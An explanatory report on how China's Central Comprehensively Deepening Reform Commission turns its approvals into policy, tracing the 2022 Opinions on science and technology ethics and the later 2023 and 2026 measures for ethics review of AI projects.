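# China's Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission and the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics

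## What the Commission is and how its approvals become policy

The Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission (中央全面深化改革委员会) is a body of the Chinese Communist Party that approves major reform documents before the Party and the government issue them. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, has chaired it since its creation in 2013. Its agenda has included household registration, football, hospital finance, national parks and the courts. In December 2021 it approved the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions), which were published the following year and are now the basis for China's ethics review of AI research and development.

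China has parallel Party and state hierarchies. The Party's Central Committee met in October 2026, with 162 full members and 117 alternates attending, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). In practice, the Political Bureau, or Politburo, and its Standing Committee rank above the Central Committee. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* lists Xi and six others as members of the Standing Committee. In the state hierarchy, the National People's Congress enacts laws, and the State Council, the cabinet, directs the ministries. Many people hold posts in both hierarchies. Li Qiang, for example, is premier and also sits on the Standing Committee. The Party leads and coordinates while the state bureaucracy administers and implements, according to a simplified account by Nis Grünberg, an analyst at the Berlin research institute MERICS,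 in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022).

### Origins and organisation

The Commission began as a Leading Group. In November 2013 the Central Committee's Third Plenum, the session that by custom deals with reform, adopted a Decision covering 60 areas and called for a group to oversee the work. The group first met in January 2014. The Party has long used leading groups to coordinate ministries, which report upwards and seldom to each other, by seating the heads of several agencies under a chair who outranks them all. According to *The Party Commissions Behind Economy and Reform*, a June 2024 report by the consultancy Hutong Research, Party rules had treated leading groups as ad hoc bodies for special or temporary tasks. In March 2018 the Central Committee turned this group and several others into commissions, with a permanent place in the Party's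 structure. In *Publication of the Full Text of the Plan for Deepening the Reform*, which introduces its translation of the reorganisation plan, the Washington think tank CSIS described the whole reorganisation as a significant shift of authority from the State Council to the Party.

Xi's three deputies are Li Qiang; Wang Huning, who heads the Party's main advisory body; and Cai Qi, first secretary of the Party's Secretariat. All three attended the 29 August 2024 meeting as deputies, according to Xinhua's official report, *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第六次会议强调*. The full list of members is not public, but Grünberg put the number at 40 or more senior officials.

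The Commission's Office handles its daily work and sits inside the Central Policy Research Office, the Party's leading think tank and drafting office. Wang Huning ran both offices until 2020, when he gave up the Policy Research Office, according to Caixin's *Former Disciplinary Official to Head Party’s Ideology Think Tank* (2020). Tang Fangyu has been the Policy Research Office's director since January 2026, according to Caixin's *China Names Veteran Theorist to Lead Top Policy Office* (2026), and a photo caption in Pak's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) still gave him that title at the end of October. Wang kept the Commission's Office. An official biography in Xinhua's *Brief introductions of members of CPC central leading bodies* (2022) listed him as its director, as did Hutong Research in June 2024, and he probably still holds the post in late 2026.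 His deputy Mu Hong was in charge of the Office's routine work in January 2025, according to Qiu's *Carrying Reform Through to the End* (2025).

Below the Office are six special groups, which cover the economy and ecology, democracy and law, culture, social policy, Party building, and discipline inspection. None is devoted to science and technology. According to *Functions and significance of the central leading group for comprehensively deepening reforms* (Sasaki, 2023), existing Party departments run five of the six; the Publicity Department, for example, runs the culture group, and the Organization Department runs the Party building group. The groups meet far more often than the Commission does. In 2014, the economic group held 32 coordination meetings and 19 specialised ones, and sent five teams, with more than 60 people from over 20 departments, to study state-owned enterprises.

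Provinces, cities and counties have their own reform commissions, and some large state-owned enterprises have equivalents. Henan province delegated 176 key tasks to its departments for 2021. A county in Shaanxi had only 24 very general ones, such as continuing to improve the business environment.

### The route of a document

*Xi's Control Room*, a 2022 MERICS study by Grünberg and Brussee, gives the best account of the usual sequence, pieced together from public records. The sequence starts with an annual work plan (工作要点) that lists priorities. Xinhua reported, for instance, that the Commission's meeting on 21 April 2023 approved that year's plan, along with working rules for the Commission, its special groups and its Office. Ministries learn from the plan what their superiors expect, though it has no force outside the Party and state apparatus.

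Next, the Commission assigns each item to ministries and Party departments, which research and write a draft that is not yet binding. They appear to report to the Commission or the relevant special group as they work.

The finished draft then goes to a full meeting of the Commission, where Xi presides and other senior leaders sit alongside the heads of the agencies involved. If it passes, the wording in the official report is "deliberated and approved" (审议通过). If the wording is only "deliberated", the draft may still need revision and approval. In June 2014 the Leading Group deliberated on a plan for fiscal reform and on opinions about household registration, then sent both back for revision before they were submitted for approval. Xi also gives a speech at the meeting, and agencies afterwards hold study sessions on its "spirit".

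Strictly, the Commission's approval has no legal effect. *The Central Commission for Deepening Reform as Policy Accelerator*, a book chapter by Grünberg and Brussee, states that the Commission, as a Party organ, has no formal authority to make state law. Grünberg and Brussee also find that officials treat a document as in effect once the Commission has passed it, unless the document says otherwise. Their MERICS study cites ministerial notices to that effect and refers to a "de facto legislative function". These findings are compatible because approval obliges officials to start work, through Party discipline and career incentives, but gives courts and regulators nothing to apply against a company.

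Documents are formally issued after approval, often weeks or months later. The Central Committee and the State Council jointly issue the most important ones. Others come from the State Council alone, from a ministry, or from the two General Offices, which are the administrative headquarters of the Central Committee and the State Council and often issue documents together. The two General Offices issued the 2022 Opinions three months after the Commission approved them. They also issued the general plan for national parks in September 2017, after the Leading Group passed it that July. The 2013 Decision had called for a park system, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's planning ministry, had led a pilot from 2015.

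The force of the final text depends on what kind of document it is and who issues it.

| Kind of document | Usual issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; ranks below only the constitution |
| Administrative regulations (行政法规) | State Council | Bind everyone; rank below laws |
| Departmental rules (部门规章) | Ministries | Bind those in the ministry's field; may set limited penalties |
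| Opinions (意见) | Central Committee, State Council, General Offices, ministries | Set directions for lower bodies; cannot create penalties |
| Plans (方案) | The same bodies | Assign tasks, often with deadlines |
| Measures (办法) | Mostly ministries | Lay down procedures; some are departmental rules, others ordinary policy documents |

Most of what the Commission approves belongs in the middle of this table, among the opinions and plans, which are far from legislation. In April 2023, for example, the Commission approved opinions on promoting the private economy, but legal guarantees needed a separate statute. MERICS's *Read the CCP's policy priorities* traces the Private Economy Promotion Law from a call at the July 2024 plenum to a ministry draft in October and then to the legislature, where members spoke in favour of turning policy documents into hard legal guarantees. The legislature passed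 the law in April 2025, two years after the Commission approved the opinions.

The last stage is supervision. Local reform commissions and ministries report on implementation, and the Commission responds with further instructions. The Office has an inspection bureau for this purpose. According to an official retrospective in Zhejiang Daily (2024), the Leading Group approved the "river chiefs" scheme, which makes local officials personally responsible for the state of a river, in 2016. The two General Offices then issued it, and by June 2018 it was in place nationwide. Grünberg and Brussee are more cautious about this feedback process, because inaccurate local reports lead to worse decisions by the Commission and study sessions can become a way of signalling loyalty.

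### Two studies and their numbers

Most of what outsiders know about the Commission's output comes from counting the documents in official meeting reports. Grünberg and Brussee, using a MERICS database of policy documents, counted 66 meetings and 542 documents. They sorted the documents by type and topic and traced what happened to them after the meetings. More than 75 per cent were guidance or long-term plans, which leave the details to the implementing agencies. The Central Committee or the State Council later issued over three quarters of the documents that became public.

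Norihiro Sasaki, a professor at Japan's National Defense Academy, used news reports to identify which departments were behind each document and which body adopted it. Sasaki counted 199 documents at the Leading Group's 38 meetings up to August 2017, of which the group adopted 184, and 190 documents at the Commission's first 23 meetings, up to December 2021. In the Commission years, the five largest fields were science and technology, health care, agriculture, education and the environment. Their combined share of documents rose from about 30 per cent in 2018–19 to half in 2021.

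Other counts include 420 "reform bills" in Gore's *China's Central Commission on Comprehensively Deepening Reforms* (2021) and the more than 600 documents claimed in the official retrospective.

| Source | Meetings | Documents | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki | 38 + 23, to December 2021 | 199 + 190 | Policy documents; for the Commission years, excludes its own rules and activity reports |
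| Grünberg and Brussee, book chapter | 61, to the end of 2021 | 516 | Includes internal work reports |
| Gore | 58, to February 2021 | 420 | "Reform bills" |
| Grünberg and Brussee, MERICS study | 66, to 2022 | 542 | Documents deliberated |
| Hutong Research | 70, to June 2024 | 543 | 480 of them policy documents |
| Zhejiang Daily | 72, to June 2024 | Over 600 | "Reform documents" approved |

Part of the disagreement is about the number of meetings. Sasaki leaves out two that the Leading Group held between the Party congress of October 2017 and the group's conversion in March 2018. Adding them to 38 and 23 gives 63, the figure that Grünberg gave in January 2022. The same two meetings probably explain why a Party institute counted 29 meetings between the congresses of 2017 and 2022, while Trivium China's *Top policymaking body goes underground* (2025) counted only 27 public ones and inferred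 that two had been secret. The 27 are the meetings held under the Commission's new name, and the two Leading Group meetings bring the total to 29.

Differences in what is counted matter more. Sasaki's total and the book chapter's both cover 61 meetings, but they are 389 and 516. Much of the gap probably depends on whether work summaries, progress reports and the Commission's own rules are included. Sorting by topic is even less consistent. Hutong Research found only one document on technology and innovation before 2021, although the Commission had by then approved opinions on research integrity and on the autonomy of research institutes, and Sasaki places science and technology among the leading fields.

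The "three quarters" figure also depends on counting the General Offices as the bodies they serve. Sasaki's figures include an issuer for 133 of the 190 Commission documents. The Central Committee and State Council, or the State Council alone, issued 29; the General Offices issued 68; and departments issued 36. The first two groups together issued 73 per cent of the 133, close to the MERICS result, but without the General Offices the share is 22 per cent. The figures include no issuer for the other 57 documents, so they don't show what happened to 30 per cent of the Commission's approvals.

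### Does the Commission decide or ratify?

Grünberg and Brussee see the Commission as a policy accelerator because it outranks every ministry, and in practice the State Council, and so can set a task, force agencies to agree on a text and check the results. Sasaki takes nearly the opposite view, calling the Commission "merely a formality in approving policy proposals" and arguing that established agencies do the work as they did before. The NDRC was involved in 53 of the 190 documents and the Ministry of Finance in 37. The most important texts went on to the Politburo for adoption, and some on Party discipline and Party building appear to have reached it without passing through the Leading Group.

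The ministries' share of the work does little to show which view is right, because Grünberg and Brussee also say that ministries write the drafts. In their account, the Commission's power lies in choosing the subjects and breaking deadlocks between agencies. A large role for the NDRC is as consistent with that account as with Sasaki's.

The high approval rate does not prove that meetings are ceremonial. The Leading Group did not adopt 15 of 199 documents, and at least seven of those went up to the Politburo or its Standing Committee because they were major. From January 2015, the official reports stopped naming documents that a meeting had discussed but not approved, though such discussions still took place. Anyone counting from those reports will therefore find almost only approvals, regardless of what happens in the meetings.

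The accelerator thesis also has a weakness, because neither study compares how long documents took through the Commission with how long similar documents took without it. Grünberg and Brussee concede that their data support faster policymaking "only to a certain extent". Sasaki's figures also suggest that the Commission had fewer disputes between ministries to resolve after 2019, which matters if resolving them is how it speeds policy. More than five departments were involved in 27 of the 113 documents from its first ten meetings, but in only 10 of the 77 from the next thirteen, and 35 of those 77 came from a single department.

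Sasaki's conclusion is also narrower than it first sounds, because "formality" refers only to the meeting of the full membership. The Office and the special groups, which are part of the Commission, play what Sasaki calls the substantive role. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about whether the meeting itself adds anything. Gore plausibly answers that line bureaucracies write most of the drafts, but the Commission screens them, balances interests and gives them the highest authority, which makes them harder for lower-level officials to resist. Gore doubts that members deliberate deeply when they consider so many texts at once, and Sasaki's average of 11 documents a meeting up to September 2019 supports that doubt. By 2021 the average was five, which would allow more discussion, though Sasaki takes the fall as a sign of decline.

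The leadership has since tried to define the role of the Party centre's coordinating bodies in regulations, which the Politburo reviewed in June 2025. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), these bodies should guide and oversee major tasks but "avoid taking over others' functions". Hope, Johnson and colleagues, in *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations*, find the text consistent both with Xi tightening control and with his colleagues constraining him. They add that such commissions have no legal means of enforcement and no clear status in the system.

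Comparing a draft from before the meeting with the text issued afterward would give better evidence of what the Commission contributes. This is seldom possible because most drafts stay internal, but ministries sometimes publish a draft for comment before the document is final.

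## The making of the 2022 Opinions on science and technology ethics

The Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft of the 2022 Opinions for comment in July 2021, nearly five months before the Commission approved them, so the draft can be compared with the final version. The policy grew out of the state's plans for AI and a scandal over gene-edited babies, which at first had little to do with each other.

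### From the AI plan to a national ethics committee

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan deals with research and industry, but it also calls for ethical norms and rules for some fields by 2020, a basic system of AI laws, norms and policies by 2025, and a fuller one by 2030. In 2019 a Beijing research institute, an industry alliance and the science ministry each published AI principles with government backing. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of the Chinese academic debate, compares the three sets of principles. None of them made anyone responsible for reviewing projects before they began.

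Biomedical research already had such reviews, but they failed to stop He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, who announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The experiment's ethics review forms turned out to be forged. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, an article on Chinese embryo research law, the forgery led the government to conclude that the existing system could not deal with ethically risky research. In March 2019, a task force used the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2019) to propose such a commission under the State Council.

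The leadership chose a body with a wider remit, and on 24 July 2019 the Commission approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The plan was listed first among 11 documents that day, which also covered traditional medicine, rural infrastructure and parks along the Great Wall. Xinhua reported that the meeting called for better rules, sounder governance mechanisms and stronger oversight of ethics. A month later the government had still not released details of the plan, according to *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (Wang, 2019). *China approves ethics advisory group after CRISPR-babies scandal* (Jia, 2019) connected the decision with the outcry over He's experiment. The timing makes that plausible, although Xinhua's passage on ethics mentions neither gene editing nor AI. The idea was also older than the scandal. Zhai Xiaomei, a medical ethics expert who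 later joined the national committee, told Wang that there had "long been calls" for a top-level body.

Publications date the committee to either 2019 or 2020, probably because the Commission approved the plan in 2019 and the committee began work in 2020. It has three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and AI, according to *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*. Its creation put AI under the same body as fields in which ethics review was already routine.

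### Draft, approval and final text

The science ministry's department for supervision and research integrity released its draft on 28 July 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English version, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The draft already had the five ethical principles of the final text. Vice-minister Xiangli Bin later said in Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022) that experts in science, ethics and law had developed the principles, incorporating international rules and collecting suggestions from many scientists.

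The ministry seems to have based the opening sentence of its draft on one from the Commission. Pan and Yang (2023), in *以科学共同体实践机制推进科技伦理治理*, quote a statement from the July 2019 meeting that ethics is a value standard that scientific activity must observe. Both the draft and the final text open with a longer version of that definition.

The Commission considered the document on 17 December 2021, along with four others on the national market, government regulation, leading universities and private pensions. According to Xinhua, Xi listed all five principles. The meeting also called for monitoring and forward-looking research so that regulators could respond in time, and it warned against "generalising" (泛化) ethics issues, which means labelling too many questions as ethical.

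That warning reflects an old dispute. In *Research ethics*, a published discussion among Chinese scholars, the bioethicist Qiu Renzong recalled policymakers who felt that ethics rules hindered science. The philosopher Duan Weiwen added that some scientists and policymakers still saw looser requirements as a competitive advantage for China.

The Commission approved the document under the ministry's title, "Guiding Opinions" (指导意见), but the General Offices published it as "Opinions" (意见), so at least the title changed after Xi's meeting approved it. A translator's note in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) treats this as a downgrade in authority. That is doubtful, because the 2012 rules on Party and government documents recognise "opinions" as a document type and have no separate type for "guiding opinions". The version the Commission approved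 is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything besides the title changed afterwards. Comparing the draft with the final text shows the combined result of nearly eight months of editing, before and after the meeting.

| Subject | Draft, July 2021 | Final text, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance requirements | Four | Five; the new one is compliance with laws and regulations |
| National committee | "Highest" advisory, review and regulatory body | Guides, coordinates and promotes; no mention of rank |
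| Research that needs an ethics committee's approval | High ethical risk to humans or laboratory animals | Any research involving humans or laboratory animals |
| List of high-risk activities | An idea for study | A task for the national committee, with compulsory registration of the activities |
| Public register of ethics committees and risky projects | An idea to explore | Registration, with no mention of a public register |
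| Bans on violators | Temporary or permanent, including from the research field itself | Temporary, and only from government-funded work |
| Ethics teaching in relevant degrees | Compulsory | "Important" |
| Certification of ethics committees | No weight for certificates from bodies without Chinese government approval | Clause gone; a plan to explore certification |

The final text is stricter than the draft about which research needs review and more lenient towards violators. It also adds a reference to the Party's "centralized and unified leadership" over science and a requirement that international projects pass ethics review in every partner's country. Some readers missed the changes. *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (Zeng, 2022), a commentary published two days after the Opinions, praised them for making ethics education compulsory,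 which only the draft had done.

Two of the additions closely match Xinhua's report of the Commission's meeting. The warning against generalising ethics issues and a phrase about "positive interaction" between high-quality innovation and a high level of security are both absent from the draft, but appear in the report and the final text, where the warning is given as advice to the news media. Xi or other members may have asked for these points. It is equally possible that the ministry had already added them after the public comments, and that the meeting report drew on the revised draft. The comparison therefore shows that the text changed a good deal between the draft and the final version, but not that the Commission made the changes.

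### What the Opinions require

The Opinions begin with five requirements for governance. The first, "ethics first," is to consider ethics from the start of a project and throughout it. The second is to comply with laws and regulations. The third, "agile governance," is to track risks and adjust the rules quickly. The last two are to fit the system to China's conditions and to cooperate with other countries.

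The five ethical principles apply to the research itself:

- Advancing human wellbeing covers economic and social progress, livelihoods and the environment.
- Respecting the right to life includes avoiding physical and mental harm, protecting privacy, and guaranteeing participants the right to know and to choose. It also covers the treatment of laboratory animals.
- Fairness and justice means respect for religious and cultural differences, and no discrimination.
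- Controlling risks reasonably includes preventing misuse and avoiding danger to social, public, biological and ecological security.
- Openness and transparency includes disclosure of activities that raise major ethical issues, and reasonable participation by the public.

None of the five is specific to AI. The Opinions name AI only as one of the priority fields, alongside life sciences and medicine.

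The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee guides and coordinates ethics governance, and the science ministry runs its secretariat. The ministries and other bodies that belong to the committee write norms and oversee review in their own fields, while local governments and sector regulators supervise the institutions under them. The universities, institutes, hospitals and companies that do the research bear the main responsibility. They must identify risks, investigate violations and give their ethics committees the means to work independently. An institution that cannot set up a committee must commission another institution's committee to review its projects.

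The Opinions probably require an ethics committee only at institutions that work in areas such as life sciences, medicine and AI and whose research also touches ethically sensitive areas. The official text of the 2023 Measures, which cites the Opinions as one of its bases, requires both conditions. CSET's translation of the Opinions joins them with "or", which would mean that every company developing AI would need a committee.

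The Opinions provide for a list of high-risk activities, with compulsory registration and expert re-review. *China issues guideline to ensure use of science and technology for good* (Wu, 2022) reports that Dai Guoqing, the head of the ministry's supervision department, expected the list "within the year", with medicine, life sciences and AI as its key fields. The list came out only with the 2023 Measures.

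Violators face orders to correct or stop their work, recovery of funding, loss of honours and professional certificates, and temporary bans from government-funded research. Party members also face Party discipline, and suspected crimes go to the courts. These penalties most affect people who depend on public money or public posts. A private company that funds its own AI research has no grant to return, and opinions, as a type of policy document, cannot create fines.

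| Provision | Position in March 2022 |
|---|---|
| Ethics committees in life sciences, medicine and AI | A duty, with no deadline and no specific penalty for ignoring it |
| Committee approval for research on humans or laboratory animals | A duty, under existing regulations |
| Ethics review in each partner's country for international projects | A duty |
| Registration and expert re-review of high-risk activities | A duty that could not take full effect without the list |
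| Ethical norms for AI, life sciences and medicine | Future rules |
| Standards, registration and oversight for ethics committees | Future rules |
| Regional review centres, certification, mutual recognition of reviews | Ideas to explore or introduce gradually |
| New legislation | A subject for research in 2021–25 |

Specialists noted that the Opinions left much undecided. Wang Fei (2023), in a study of Germany's ethics committees, *德国科技伦理审查委员会的体系架构、工作机制及经验分析*, observed that scholars and the government still had to work out how China's committees should operate and who should supervise them. The law firm Han Kun (2023), in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, described the Opinions and related texts as broad guidance that lacked workable detail. In practice, the Opinions gave ministries a mandate to write rules and gave institutions a rough idea of what those rules would require.

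### Related norms, law and diplomacy

The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence appeared on 25 September 2021, between the draft and the Commission's meeting. They came from an expert committee on AI governance, separate from the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. When the science ministry published the Norms, it described them as ethical guidance and traced them to the 2017 plan. They contain six basic requirements, covering wellbeing, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy, and 18 more on managing, developing, supplying and using AI.

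The Norms are voluntary but cover AI in more detail than the Opinions do. They apply to sellers and users as well as researchers, and they include a person's right to stop an AI system at any time, which the Opinions do not. The Opinions add an institution with a duty to check projects.

The legal basis came from a revision of the Science and Technology Progress Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed on 24 December 2021, a week after the Commission's meeting. The revised law provides for a national ethics committee and requires research institutes, universities and companies to carry out ethics review under state rules. It also sets its own penalties, including confiscation of illegal gains, and serious violations can be recorded in a national database of research misconduct. The 2023 Measures cite both the law and the Opinions.

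The order of events suggests that the Opinions were edited only lightly after the Commission approved them. The final text calls for provisions on ethics oversight in the "basic legislation" for science and technology innovation, a passage that is not in the July draft. But when the Opinions were published, the revised law had already been in force since 1 January. The drafters probably wrote the passage before the law passed and then left it unchanged.

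The same ideas soon appeared in Chinese diplomacy. In November 2022 China submitted a position paper on the ethical governance of AI to the United Nations. It repeats the "ethics first" requirement and the aim of using AI for good, and it opposes exclusive blocs that obstruct other countries' technological development. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, also puts ethics first and calls for ethics review systems. Neither document places duties on Chinese laboratories or companies.

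### Chinese arguments over the design

Much of the debate is about the independence of ethics committees, because the institution that wants a project to go ahead also appoints and funds the committee that can stop it. The Opinions require institutions to let their committees work independently, but do not require outside members. In 2021, the health authorities had proposed a partial remedy for medical research. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, projects with significant ethical conflicts would also need review from outside the institution or by a higher committee.

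Officials answered that the in-house committee's decision would not be final. In the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Guideline Will Enhance Oversight of Research in Frontier Fields* (2022), Dai said high-risk proposals would also go through several rounds of review by local regulators. This answers the objection only for projects on the high-risk list, because the institution still largely supervises the rest itself. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a study of biomedical research, proposes provincial and city committees that would train and regularly evaluate the in-house ones. It also finds the responsibilities of the three national subcommittees too broad and suggests working groups for particular technologies.

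Ethics committee review comes from medicine and may also not suit AI. Huang (2024), in *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees*, traces it to the 1975 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the international code for medical research, which called for an independent committee to examine each experimental protocol. A medical trial has a protocol and a known group of participants who can consent, whereas an AI system can change after the review and affect people who never agreed to take part. Li and Liu, in *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点*, argue that digital technologies need new methods of governance because they reach into basic human activities such as communication and thinking. Ma, in *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究*, likewise sees a conflict between static review and fast-changing technology.

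Huang argues for committees on the grounds that law moves too slowly. Regulators who act early know too little about a technology, but if they wait, it may become too established to control. A committee can act sooner, and it doesn't need to settle questions of moral theory, because its job is to reach a judgement that people with different expertise can all accept. This is a good argument for some review before a project starts. It is a weaker answer to Ma, because a committee can respond to a changing system only if someone brings the project back for review, and the Opinions call for continuous tracking only of high-risk activities.

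Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, takes a middle position. In his commentary, he treats life-science ethics as a useful reference for AI but questions whether low-risk AI projects need full review, suggesting that developers could simply file a record of them. He has sat on the national ethics committee's AI body since 2020, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. Liu, Yang and Gao (2021), in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, had already proposed extending AI oversight in stages as the technology developed.

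Zhao (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, is more critical, finding that ethics review in China is often a formality. Zhao blames confusion about its purpose. In Zhao's view, review rests on social norms that nobody can enforce like law, so it can judge whether a project is reasonable but cannot control every risk. Zhao would require review committees only in sensitive fields and have regulators use the committees' findings together with security assessments. This is close to the narrower reading of the Opinions, though it would still depend on a clear definition of "sensitive".

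Evidence on how institutions have responded is limited. *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026), a survey of 313 institutions and companies, found some progress, but also incomplete internal rules, ineffective reviews, and a lack of regular training and risk monitoring. Companies had the most urgent need to improve.

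## How AI projects are reviewed under the 2023 and 2026 measures

The health authorities were the first to write detailed rules after the 2022 Opinions. According to Han Kun, the National Health Commission and three other agencies issued review measures for life-science and medical research involving people in February 2023. The 2023 Measures extended ethics review to every field that autumn, and the 2026 AI Measures adapted it to AI. The ministry's notice issuing the 2023 Measures records the agreement of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a different Party body, and does not mention the reform Commission.

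### The general rules of 2023

Ten bodies, led by the science ministry, issued the 2023 Measures, which took effect on 1 December that year. The industry ministry and the military's science and technology commission also signed, but the CAC did not.

The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), in AGORA's English text, cover research on people and animals, and other work that may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Research that uses personal data counts as research on people, which is enough to bring many AI projects under the Measures. An ethics committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the technology, ethics and law, and people of different genders. It must also include members from outside the institution, which the 2022 Opinions had not required, though one or two would be enough.

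The Measures also contain the list of high-risk activities that the Opinions had promised. Four of its seven entries concern biology and medicine, such as research that alters the genes of human embryos. The other three concern the development of AI:

- "human-computer fusion systems" with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems with "the ability to mobilize public opinion" or steer social awareness;
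- "automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy", for uses that involve risks to safety or health.

Projects on the list need expert re-review after their own committee has passed them.

### From the AI draft to the final text

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) took over the drafting for AI and published its *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) for comment in August 2025. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the final text to 20 March 2026, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that the ministry announced it on 3 April. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, called the measures the country's first dedicated rules of this kind. The science ministry still coordinates ethics supervision across all fields, while the industry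 ministry leads on AI.

The three AI entries on the re-review list survived unchanged, as did most deadlines. Other parts changed more.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | Eleven | Ten: the culture ministry and the financial regulator left, and the education ministry joined |
| Who must have a committee | Institutions with the necessary means | Institutions that meet the conditions in the 2023 Measures |
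| Risk assessment by the applicant | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected application |
| Privacy | Not a separate review criterion | One of six criteria |
| Intellectual property | Respect for it is an ethical principle | No longer among the principles |
| Service centres | May review and re-review projects | May do both, but not for the same project |
| Laws named for penalties | Science and Technology Progress Law | Also the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

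The new rule on service centres removes a conflict of interest, because a centre could otherwise have checked its own work. The final text also narrows the risk assessment. The draft would have required developers to consider how criminals or careless users might use a system. The final text requires them to assess only the risks from its expected application, although it adds monitoring and emergency plans. A committee can still ask about misuse, but an applicant who leaves it out has arguably submitted a complete file. The industry ministry's official explanation of the final text does not discuss this change.

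### One project through the procedure

Suppose a private company in Zhejiang wants to build a recommendation model for a news and video app with 50 million users. The model will choose what each user sees, so it could sway public opinion. The company has an ethics committee. Without one, it would have to commission a service centre, a specialised body that local governments or ministries may set up to review projects for other organisations.

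The project's leader applies for review before work begins. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article, includes a full translation of the 2026 AI Measures, which list the contents of the application. It includes a plan covering the project's aims, funding and staff, how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the company will test the model, and who will use it. It also includes a risk assessment, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies, and the leader's signed promise to respect ethics and research integrity.

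The committee then chooses a procedure. Two members can handle a project whose risks don't exceed those of daily life, and an emergency review normally takes no more than 72 hours. This model needs the general procedure, which requires a meeting of at least five members with backgrounds in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Five is only the quorum, and the committee must still have at least seven members. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), written for European standards bodies, mistakenly gives five as the committee's size.

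The members work through six criteria. For this model they might ask:

- Human wellbeing: does the project have scientific and social value, and do its benefits justify the risks?
- Fairness: do the training data or the design put some groups at a disadvantage?
- Controllability: can the model withstand manipulation by fake accounts, and can users change or override its choices?
- Transparency: does the company explain what the model is for and how it works?
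- Accountability: do logs allow investigators to trace a bad outcome to its source?
- Privacy: does the company protect users' viewing histories?

The text sets no test scores or thresholds for any of these, so two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same file and both comply with it.

Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee approves the project, sends it back for revision and another review, or rejects it. The 2023 Measures, which fill gaps in the AI rules, require a two-thirds majority of the members present, which means four votes if five members are present. The project leader has three working days to appeal. If the appeal has good grounds, the committee decides again within seven working days.

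Because the model can sway public opinion, approval at this stage is only preliminary. The company now applies to the provincial department in charge, whereas a centrally owned state enterprise would apply to the relevant ministry. The department convenes at least five experts, none from the company's committee, and has 30 days to reply. The experts check whether the first review followed the rules and whether its conclusions were reasonable, in light of "the requirements of technology development" and conditions in China. Two thirds of all panel members must agree on the panel's opinion. The company's committee then bases its final decision on that opinion.

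The two stages can take 60 days, or longer if either body extends its deadline. After approval, the company has 30 days to register the project on a national platform. Its committee must review the project again at least every six months, or every 12 months for projects not on the list. The committee can suspend or stop the project. If the risks change significantly, the project must go through both stages again.

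A company that skips these steps breaks the rules, but the rules set no fines of their own. According to SESEC, regulators must rely on penalties in existing laws. The 2023 Measures do name the violations, which include forging an approval, starting a project without one and going beyond what the committee approved.

### The exemption for projects under CAC rules

The company might avoid the second stage. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures allows a project to skip expert re-review if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and if those rules cover ethics. The CAC runs most of these procedures. The ministry explains that the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies. The project still needs approval from the company's own committee.

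For recommendation models, the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms overlap almost completely with the second AI entry on the re-review list. The rules require filing from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, which is nearly the same wording as the entry. They also require companies to have a system for ethics review. The entry may therefore lead to few re-reviews, even though it seems to cover the most consumer AI.

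However, ethics review takes place before development starts, while a company files its algorithm within ten working days of launching the service. Article 26 does not specify whether a future duty to file is enough for the exemption, or who decides. A cautious company would ask the provincial department before relying on the exemption.

None of the 37 articles requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs says they must. Article 26 instead allows CAC oversight to replace part of the ethics review. The newsletter may have had the CAC's own rules in mind, but those require companies to maintain a review system, not to show approval for each project. CAC officials could still ask for such proof in practice.

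### Evidence of practice

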